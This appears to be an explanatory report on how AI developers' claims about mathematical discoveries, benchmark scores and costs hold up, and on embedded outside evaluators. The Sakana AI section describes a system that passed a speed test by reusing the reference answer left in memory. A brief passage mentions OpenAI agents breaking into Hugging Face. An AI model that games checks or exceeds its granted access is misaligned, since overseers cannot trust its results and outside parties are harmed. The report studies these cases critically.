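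### The Yang–Mills committee

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a language model's proof that the quantum version of Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists have used the theory for decades to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, but nobody had proved this before. The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a prize of $1 million each. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, remained open.

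OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem. In a statement of 3 November, the committee said it was checking whether the definitions and the theorem matched the standard ones, and whether the Lean version matched the written one (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). The written version was 1,147 pages long, according to Lausson (2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*).

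The committee found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" because it did not establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Even a valid Lean proof of that theorem would not have justified the announcement. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer can determine whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

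They also criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier work the construction builds on. Lean can't detect this fault, because a proof can be valid without citing anything.

The committee had kept the material private while it worked, which angered many mathematicians. It put the Lean proof online on 10 November with part still missing, according to Lausson's *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later it released everything else it had, marked as unassessed. The committee argued that a short, fixed delay lets reviewers publish a proof together with an account of what it establishes, but accepted that the group applying such a policy shouldn't be the one to set it. Another drawback of the secrecy was that for several weeks only five people could look for mistakes.

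### The 722 manuscripts

Few results are checked by a dedicated committee. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a single sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised another 14, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements.

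The withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the total, and the withdrawn and revised ones together are 2.4%. These figures are minimums, because they cover only the mistakes people found within a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected more. The manuscripts also depend on each other, so one mistake can invalidate several results.

A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said the release included Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and that more would follow. Two days after the release, Actu Alt Plus's *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 manuscripts that Lean had checked, 22% of the total.

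That left 560 manuscripts for people to check. If each took an expert one week, the work would take one person almost eleven years. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that an association of professional mathematicians said nobody had asked for this work and called the mass release a display of power. The association urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and the Fields medallist Terence Tao shared its statement. OpenAI replied that it welcomed scrutiny and would fix or withdraw faulty papers.

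### Is the result new?

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved ones. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), Bloom pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions already in print. "Open" on the website meant that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post.

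The solutions were correct, and finding them was useful, since a forgotten paper may describe the same problem in different words. But finding them showed that GPT-5 could search the literature, which is much less surprising than solving ten problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve.

No search can prove that a result is new, because it may miss an earlier paper. A model may also reproduce an idea from an obscure solution in its training data without citing it. The best evidence of novelty is usually that specialists who know the problem's history have looked for an earlier solution and found none. OpenAI got such support in May 2026, when another model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom was among the mathematicians who verified that result. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*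 noted that the claim faced extra scrutiny because of OpenAI's earlier one.

Two groups can also work on the same problem at once. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, when a smooth external force acts on it. The official problem allows such a force, though some readers may have expected a proof without one. OpenAI also published a Lean version of the proof.

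People could question how OpenAI had arrived at its proof without doubting the proof itself. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year on related problems with the help of AI models. The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives both sides' dates. Buckmaster said that the pair obtained important results on related equations on 15 August and had a first proof formally verified on 22 August. OpenAI said it started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and reached its result on 5 September. Mills's *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied any ties to the other research.

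Even a rumour helps a company decide which problems are worth an expensive attempt. To establish whether OpenAI's agents received anything more specific, an outsider would have to see their instructions and the 2.7 million messages they exchanged, because the published proof doesn't show what the agents were given.

### How much did the AI do?

Developers' descriptions of how people and models divided the work vary widely. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* said of the ten August 2026 results that the model found the arguments, people used the model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI put the average effort at about three hours of thinking by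 ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive service. The Navier–Stokes proof took roughly 10,000 agents 88 hours.

All three descriptions come from OpenAI, and outsiders couldn't repeat the work because the models were not public. OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning with the October results. These give some idea of how the model worked, but a summary can leave out a hint in the prompt or a person's decision to abandon one approach and try another. Complete records of the prompts and the model's output would be better evidence, but they would have to include the failed runs for a reader to tell how often people had intervened before the successful one.

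### Grading the Mathematical Olympiad

A competition fixes some of these conditions in advance. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, over two days, according to Scientific American. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems, for 35 of the 42 points. The threshold for a gold medal was 35, so one point less would have reduced either result to silver.

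| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | The Olympiad's official coordinators | Three former medallists recruited by OpenAI |
| Procedure | The same criteria as for students | Independent grading, then unanimous agreement |
| Score | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 |

Google DeepMind's grading was more independent than OpenAI's, and OpenAI's graders did not have the Olympiad's marking scheme. But both companies published their models' proofs, so any mathematician could grade them again. The difference in graders therefore matters less than it would for a secret test.

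The graders saw only the finished proofs. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used and whether people helped. Both companies said their models kept to the students' time limit of four and a half hours a day. A time limit restricts a model much less than a student, because the developer can run many copies at once.

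Google also said it had given its model general hints on how to approach Olympiad questions and solutions to earlier problems. The essay *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* describes this as modest help, far less than the preparation human competitors get. That seems fair, but a customer who types in a problem without such material is not using the same system that earned the medal.

### Sakana AI's fast programs

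The test used to check a program can be wrong, even though running a program seems simpler than reading a proof. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system that used language models to write kernels, the small programs that do calculations on a GPU. The company said the kernels were often 10 to 100 times faster than the ordinary versions in PyTorch, a standard AI software library.

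Sakana's test ran the ordinary program and the new kernel on the same input, compared their answers and measured the time. The ordinary program left its correct answer in the chip's memory. A new kernel could then reuse that memory as its own output without doing the whole calculation. When one did, the test recorded a correct answer produced in almost no time.

Sakana had published the code, so outsiders found the fault within about a day. One programmer ran the two programs in the opposite order, and the new kernel failed because no correct answer was in memory yet. Another measurement showed that a kernel reported to be about 150 times faster than the original was actually about three times slower.

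A rough calculation would also have raised doubts. If the ordinary program runs at 2% of a chip's peak speed, no replacement can be more than 50 times faster unless it does less arithmetic. Common operations such as multiplying large matrices usually run at far more than 2% of peak speed.

Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way to cheat, apologised, and said it had closed this loophole and others in its test. It also revised the paper and its results. There is no sign that Sakana intended to deceive anyone. A system that searches for the highest score will tend to find faults in the scoring, so the best results are the most worth checking by hand.

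### What a discovery says about the model

A verified discovery proves that a model can do something at least once. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics. But a discovery doesn't show how often the model succeeds. The same press release could result whether the model solved ten problems out of ten or ten out of 4,000.

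The October release is unusually informative because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. It gave the model about 4,000, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported, and claimed results on 372 of them:

- 372 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 9%

The share of problems the model fully solved is lower, since the 372 include cases of partial progress. The rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose, so it may not apply to another mathematician's problem. But 9% is remarkable for problems that specialists had left unsolved. The failures don't make the successes less impressive, and they matter mainly to someone deciding whether to rely on the model.

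OpenAI said that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions in August would cost about $2,000 in total, or $200 per problem. If this covers only the successful attempts, it leaves out the cost of failures, much as DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 left out the cost of experiments. If OpenAI had tried 100 problems at $200 each and solved only these ten, it would have spent $20,000, or $2,000 per solution. Picking the best of many attempts raises benchmark scores in a similar way.

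Problems also differ in importance. One may have stayed open for decades because everyone who tried to solve it failed, or because hardly anyone tried. Epoch AI therefore relies on mathematicians to sort the problems in its benchmark by significance, which proof checkers cannot judge.

First Proof avoids some of these difficulties by fixing the list of problems beforehand. Harvey's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* (2026) describes how eleven mathematicians took ten problems from their own research and kept the solutions unpublished. A model therefore couldn't find the answers in the literature, and a developer couldn't quietly drop the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten.

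The model produced a proof for every problem. PulseAugur's automatic summary, *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, says experts thought at least five were probably correct and changed their minds about another that had first seemed right. Up to half of the proofs may have been wrong. Later models are much stronger, but the October figures don't show how many false proofs the model wrote for the 3,600 or so problems on which OpenAI claimed nothing. A mathematician who gets a proof from such a model without a Lean version still has to check whether it is correct.

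## How often past claims held up

Benchmark scores are the only claims that outsiders have checked in large numbers. Three projects have compared scores from different testers, and their results appear to conflict. Epoch AI found almost no exaggeration by developers. The researcher Sam Donahue found that developers' scores were five points too high on average. A third study found that when organisations reported scores for the same model on the same benchmark, the scores differed by more than five points about half the time.

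### Seven developers on one test

Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA-Diamond score with its own:

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
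| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The standard error measures how far chance could have moved Epoch's score. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. No model's difference was larger than one standard error, and Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

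A single comparison of this kind can detect only large gaps. With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a difference has to reach 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. If a developer's score were five points too high and the standard error were 2.7, Epoch would notice slightly less than half the time.

Averaging the models gives a more sensitive test. Mistral has to be left out because it published no score of its own, and Epoch used another tester's result that the company had endorsed. For the other seven:

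- average difference = 8.0 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.1 points
- standard error of the average = √(sum of the squared standard errors) ÷ 7 ≈ 1.0 point

The true average is therefore probably between −0.9 and 3.1 points. Developers may have exaggerated by up to about three points on average, or not at all, but an average of five points on this test is very unlikely.

The seven differences also vary by only 1.0 point, while Epoch's standard errors imply they would typically vary by about 2.7. This is probably because Epoch's standard errors include the chance effect of which 198 questions are in the test, and the developers used the same questions. The standard error of the average difference is 0.4 points when calculated from the actual variation. On that basis, the developers' scores are probably about one point too high, though seven models are too few to be sure.

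### 194 matched pairs

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a study Donahue did as a fellow of the AI safety research programme SPAR, reports 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks. In each pair, the developer and an independent tester had scored the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55).

The individual gaps vary far more than this narrow interval suggests. Its width, with 194 pairs, implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. The distribution is skewed, with the developer's score far higher in some pairs. If the gaps followed a bell curve, the developer's score would be the lower one in about a third of the pairs. Subtracting five points from every self-reported score would therefore be a poor correction.

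A five-point difference still matters when comparing countries. Donahue gives three estimates of the American lead over China, ranging from 1.4% to 6.8%. Comparing one company's self-reported score with another's independent score could create a false lead of that size or hide a real one.

Donahue combined three existing collections of scores instead of testing the models himself. The collections held about 2,500 self-reported scores and over 5,000 independent ones, and he used a language model to match the two kinds. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that he also checked whether the two testers had used the same method. Where the documentation didn't specify the method, he relied on the language model's answer.

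The documentation rarely describes how a test was run. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had both reported a model's result on a benchmark. On average, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature and the token limit, and the outsiders' records contained 17% of them. Some of Donahue's five-point gap must therefore come from undocumented differences in method.

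Donahue's website also contains some careless statements. The main page reports no significant difference between American and Chinese developers in how much they over-reported (p = 0.29). *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives p = 0.13 for the same comparison. Both values are above the usual limit of 0.05, so the conclusion is the same. The methods page gives an example in which the two scores differ by 0.2 points and calls it typical, but the average difference is 25 times larger. Donahue's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including an arbitrary cut-off for outliers and a bias towards reasoning models.

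The comparison between countries is also less precise than it sounds. With a standard deviation of 11 points, the averages would have to differ by about three points to be statistically significant, assuming half of the pairs came from each country. The study is evidence against the idea that Chinese developers exaggerate much more than American ones, but it can't rule out a small difference in either direction.

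### Several reports of the same result

Reuel and colleagues collected 101,955 published results and grouped them by model and benchmark. Of the 49,865 combinations, 98.2% had results from only one party. Most of the results came from outsiders, so this figure is not the share of developers' claims that nobody had checked. On MMLU-Pro, for example, 383 of 401 models had only independent scores, six had only a developer's score, and 12 had both. Outsiders had therefore tested two thirds of the 18 models for which developers had published a score.

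That left about 900 combinations of model and benchmark with results from more than one party. Reuel and colleagues report that these results differed by more than 5% of the scale, or five points on a test scored out of 100, in 7.2% of combinations. They also compared results within metric groups, where several organisations had used the same measure, and found differences that large in 94 of 181 groups, or 51.9%. Those groups can cover at most 181 of the roughly 900 combinations, so the 7.2% figure seems to count the rest as agreeing even though they had no comparable scores, which makes the 51.9% figure more useful.

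Counting every gap of more than five points as a disagreement overstates how often testers really disagree, because some gaps that large arise by chance. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 ten times on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. Its average score was 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Two honest testers who each ran that model once would get scores more than five points apart about 46% of the time. Most benchmarks have more questions, so chance affects their scores less.

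Some apparent disagreements may also come from confusing one test or model with another. When Reuel and colleagues checked a sample of 200 benchmark names, their software had identified 77.4% correctly. One of the largest gaps they report is between two scores for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from another tester, Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may well have tested different models.

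Other large gaps are real but don't come from dishonesty. LLaMA 65B has scored both 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU because two testers used different evaluation harnesses, according to *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the database behind much of this work.

The 51.9% also doesn't show whose score was higher. GPT-5's reported scores on MATH-500 range from 84.7% to 98.9%. The lowest is from LLM Stats, a site that collects developers' own figures, and the highest is from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. In this case the developer does not seem to have exaggerated.

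### Why the answers differ

| | Epoch AI | Donahue | Reuel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 7 | 194 | 181 |
| Benchmarks | 1 | 15 | Many |
| Whose scores | Developers and Epoch | Developers and outsiders | Any two or more organisations |
| Result | Developers 1.1 points higher | Developers 5.0 points higher | 51.9% more than 5 points apart |

If developers' scores were too low as often as they were too high, and the gaps had a standard deviation of eight points, about half of the gaps would still be larger than five points. The result from Reuel and colleagues is therefore compatible both with no exaggeration on average and with Donahue's figure of five points.

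The difference between Epoch's one point and Donahue's five probably comes mostly from the choice of benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, which leaves a tester few decisions. Donahue's own example of a small gap was also on GPQA-Diamond. In tests of agents, the scaffold can change a score far more. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) notes that Devstral Small 2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, scored 68.0% on SWE-bench Verified with its developer's scaffold and 56.4% with the one on the public leaderboard. A few gaps this large can raise an average considerably.

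Epoch and Donahue also chose models differently. Epoch used each developer's best model, and a company that releases a leading model can expect many people to test it. Donahue included lesser-known models, but only if somebody had tested them independently. Neither sample covers models that nobody outside the company has tested, whose scores could be more or less exaggerated.

A developer can also get a higher score without saying anything false, because it knows its model's best settings and can report the best of several configurations. When Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of equally good systems, the one with more configurations to choose from appeared to win 71% to 88% of the time.

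None of the three comparisons can detect contamination either. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that progress on that benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it models had seen in training. An independent tester could still have reproduced those scores exactly.

A self-reported score on a simple question-and-answer test is usually within a few points of what others measure. On a test for agents, a lead of five or even ten points means little unless both models used the same scaffold.

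### Verdicts on individual claims

No comparable statistics exist for claims about cost, hardware or discoveries, so the evidence consists of individual cases. They fall under four verdicts:

- **Confirmed:** outsiders repeated the test or checked the result, and it held up.
- **True but widely misread:** the number held up, but it meant less than many readers thought.
- **Not reproduced:** outsiders repeated or checked the work, and the claim failed.
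- **Still unverifiable:** outsiders don't have the evidence to decide. The claim may well be true.

| Kind of claim | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and cost | DeepSeek: V3's training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, worth $5.6 million | Still unverifiable |
| | DeepSeek: turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000 | Still unverifiable |
| | Meta: Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Still unverifiable |
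| Hardware | DeepSeek: V3 was trained on 2,048 H800s | Still unverifiable |
| | Meituan: LongCat-2.0 was trained only on Chinese chips | Still unverifiable |
| Training method | DeepSeek: reinforcement learning takes a 32-billion-parameter base model to 47% on AIME 2024 | Confirmed |
| | Sapient: a brain-inspired design explains the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score | Not reproduced |
| Benchmark score | Sapient: the same model solves 41% of ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles | Confirmed |
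| | OpenAI: gpt-oss-20b scores 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified | Confirmed |
| | Z.ai: GLM-5.2 is the strongest open model for coding | Confirmed |
| | Z.ai: GLM-5.2 is between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding | Not reproduced |
| | Meta: Llama 4 Maverick has a rating of 1417 on LMArena | True but widely misread |
| | DeepSeek: V4 Pro is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 on DeepSeek's chosen tests | True but widely misread |
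| | OpenAI: o3 solves over 25% of FrontierMath | Still unverifiable |
| | HyperWrite: Reflection 70B beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested | Not reproduced |
| Discovery or feat | Google DeepMind: its model scored 35 of 42 at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | Confirmed |
| | OpenAI: a model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances | Confirmed |
| | OpenAI: a model proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory is well defined | Confirmed |
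| | OpenAI: its Navier–Stokes proof had no ties to a rival team's research | Still unverifiable |
| | OpenAI: GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | Not reproduced |
| | Sakana AI: its system writes GPU programs that are 10 to 100 times faster | Not reproduced |

Some cases fit more than one verdict. Many people misread DeepSeek's cost figures and o3's score, but nobody outside the companies has been able to confirm the numbers, so "true but widely misread" would overstate the evidence. Meta's compute figure gets the same verdict as DeepSeek's, even though hardly anyone disputed it, because in both cases the published numbers are consistent with one another but only the developer has the logs.

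#### Claims that people doubted and that proved right

OpenAI's score for gpt-oss-20b looked wrong for months. OpenAI reported that the larger model in the family, gpt-oss-120b, scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but it scored only 26% on the public leaderboard. Mavrin found in the leaderboard's records that the model had tried 860 times to use an editing tool, "apply_patch", which the leaderboard's scaffold didn't provide. OpenAI had trained the model with that tool but had not published the tools or scaffold it used for its own test.

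Mavrin worked out what was missing by giving gpt-oss-20b tasks without describing any tools and recording which ones it tried to use. He then rebuilt those tools and wrote a scaffold that used the model's own message format. The results almost exactly matched OpenAI's:

| Test of gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | Mavrin |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning effort | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium reasoning effort | 53.2% | 53.3% |
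| AIME 2025 with tools, medium reasoning effort | 90.4% | 91.7% |

The match is partly luck, since the first result has a margin of error of about four points. The tests also differed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company used 477 of the 500 problems. Mavrin used all 500, and at high effort he restarted runs in which the model had run out of space for its reasoning. But the 23 extra problems could have changed the score by only a few points, far too few to explain a result in the twenties.

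DeepSeek's account of how it trained its models met similar doubts. Fortune (2025) reported in March that American commentators had tried to dismiss it. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that the technical innovations were real and some were new. Other laboratories have used DeepSeek's reinforcement learning successfully, which is stronger evidence than his opinion, but neither confirms what DeepSeek spent.

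### Why the table gives no failure rate

Outsiders reached a verdict on 14 of the 21 claims, and five of those 14 failed. This failure rate doesn't represent AI claims in general, because most of these cases are well known, and claims often become well known because somebody disputes them.

Counting only publicly disputed claims can greatly overstate how often claims are false. Suppose developers make 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false. If half of the false claims and 1% of the true ones cause public disputes, ten false claims and about ten true ones will be disputed. About half of the disputed claims will be false, compared with 2% of all claims.

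CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind American models, while DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggested two months. The website Live in the Future divided the first figure by the second and concluded that self-reported scores exaggerate China's position by a factor of four. One model from one company is too little evidence for a general rate, and CAISI had found no false scores.

Choosing the claims by a rule before checking them gives a better estimate. Epoch did this by taking the best model it had tested from each developer, and it found no significant gap in any of the seven cases. But with only seven cases, the true share of models with a detectable gap could be as high as 35%, even if the models were a random sample.

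Hochlehnert and colleagues got a much worse result for a different kind of claim. They retested models from six projects that had used reinforcement learning to make DeepSeek's small distilled models better at mathematics. They ran each model ten times on each AIME contest and compared it with the model it started from:

| Project | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 | Did the improvement hold up? |
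|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 points | 8.0 points | Yes |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 points | 4.7 points | Partly |
| II-Thought | 3.3 points | 1.7 points | Partly |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 points | 1.7 points | No |
| Open-RS3 | 1.0 point | 2.4 points | No |
| Light-R1 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points | No |

The last column reflects the researchers' overall judgement, which was also based on other tests. The Open-RS project had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks. Only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the benchmarks.

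These claims were easier to get wrong than the ones Epoch checked. An improvement is the difference between two scores, and chance affects both. AIME has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. Running the same model on different computers also changed its score by up to eight points. Developers who work towards a particular contest may end up with a model that suits it, which would explain why most of the larger gains shrank on the following year's questions. In the same study, reinforcement learning still clearly improved several base models, and fine-tuning on worked solutions gave reliable gains.

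Failure rates therefore depend heavily on the kind of claim, and a single rate for all AI claims would mean little. It would also be hard to measure. Chaudhury judged that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of the claims in developers' documents, so checking 100 of them at random would settle only about 21, and those might not resemble the rest.

Türkoğlu took a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, but measured the quality of their evidence rather than whether their claims were true. Eight of the reports included a third-party evaluation. Eight compared their model with rivals rerun under the same conditions, while 22 copied at least some of the rivals' scores from other reports. Scores for the same model can differ by several points between testers, so copied scores can easily put the wrong model ahead.

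### What the successful claims had in common

Whether a claim could be confirmed or disproved depended on access to the result. The seven unverifiable claims concern either past events inside a company or a model version it never released. For the other 14, outsiders had something they could run, read or grade. Access didn't make the claims more likely to be true. People quickly disproved the claims about Reflection 70B and Sakana's programs because the files were public.

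Developers' narrow claims held up better than the conclusions they drew from them. Sapient's score held up, but its explanation for the score did not. Z.ai was probably right about how GLM-5.2 compared with other open models, but not about how it compared with closed ones.

Claims checked by outside experts also seem to have held up better. Outside experts checked the Olympiad proofs, the unit-distance result and the Yang–Mills proof, while Sakana and HyperWrite relied on tests that they or a business partner had run. With so few cases, these patterns are only suggestive. Developers may also be more willing to invite experts when they are already confident of the result.

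Surprise alone is a poor guide to whether a claim will hold up. A proof about Yang–Mills theory held up, even though it was far more surprising than a small company's failed claim that its language model, Reflection 70B, was slightly better than others.

An early failure to reproduce a result isn't a reliable sign that the claim is false, either. Outsiders at first failed to reproduce two of the seven claims that were later confirmed: DeepSeek's 47% on AIME 2024 and OpenAI's score for gpt-oss-20b.

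## Who may look inside a developer, and what the law makes it report

Training a model produces records that nobody can recover from the finished model. The training log gives the time of each step and the number of tokens processed so far. The cluster's scheduling software lists jobs, including abandoned runs, with the chips and hours each one used. Developers also hold the training data, unreleased versions of the model, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

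These records could settle most disputes about compute and cost. If DeepSeek had reported only half the tokens and GPU-hours it used for V3, anyone with the training log could see that, and they could find any earlier attempts in the job list. Checking some capability claims also requires private material. For example, only someone with access to the December 2024 version of o3 could have checked its FrontierMath score.

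### Levels of access

| What the evaluator can use | Claims the evaluator can check |
|---|---|
| A public app or API | How well the current version performs |
| Downloadable parameters | The model's size, and its performance on a fixed copy |
| An unreleased version or checkpoint | Scores announced before release, and changes during training |
| Private documents and written answers | Whether the company's evidence supports its public conclusions |
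| Internal data and conversations with staff | Growth in compute, unreleased models and how the company made decisions |
| Original logs, invoices and machines, chosen by the evaluator | Total compute, cost, hardware and abandoned runs |

A higher level of access doesn't always include the lower ones. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models in 2026 but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. It could therefore analyse the scores but not rerun the tests.

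Most outside testing used to happen at the third level. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version isn't enough. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, gives the example of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually test.

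METR has also worked at the fourth level. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this material can tell whether an argument is sound, but the company selects and writes most of the evidence.

### METR at Anthropic

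In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive it. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions.

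METR had been working at Anthropic since August. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

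METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's estimate had a wide margin of error even with employee-like access, partly because the rate of improvement is hard to measure.

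METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. An outsider with only public information could not have ruled out that cause. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic considers information about compute and training commercially sensitive.

For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and which findings depended on the redacted material.

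Access to the private version nevertheless showed that a public statement was misleading. In August Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, with a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the estimate, but readers could easily have thought the speedup was well below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

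METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. This check was the part of the project closest to an audit of compute, but Anthropic dropped it midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

### The four OpenAI pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

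| Evaluator | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site; one public report |
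| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

The evaluators publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

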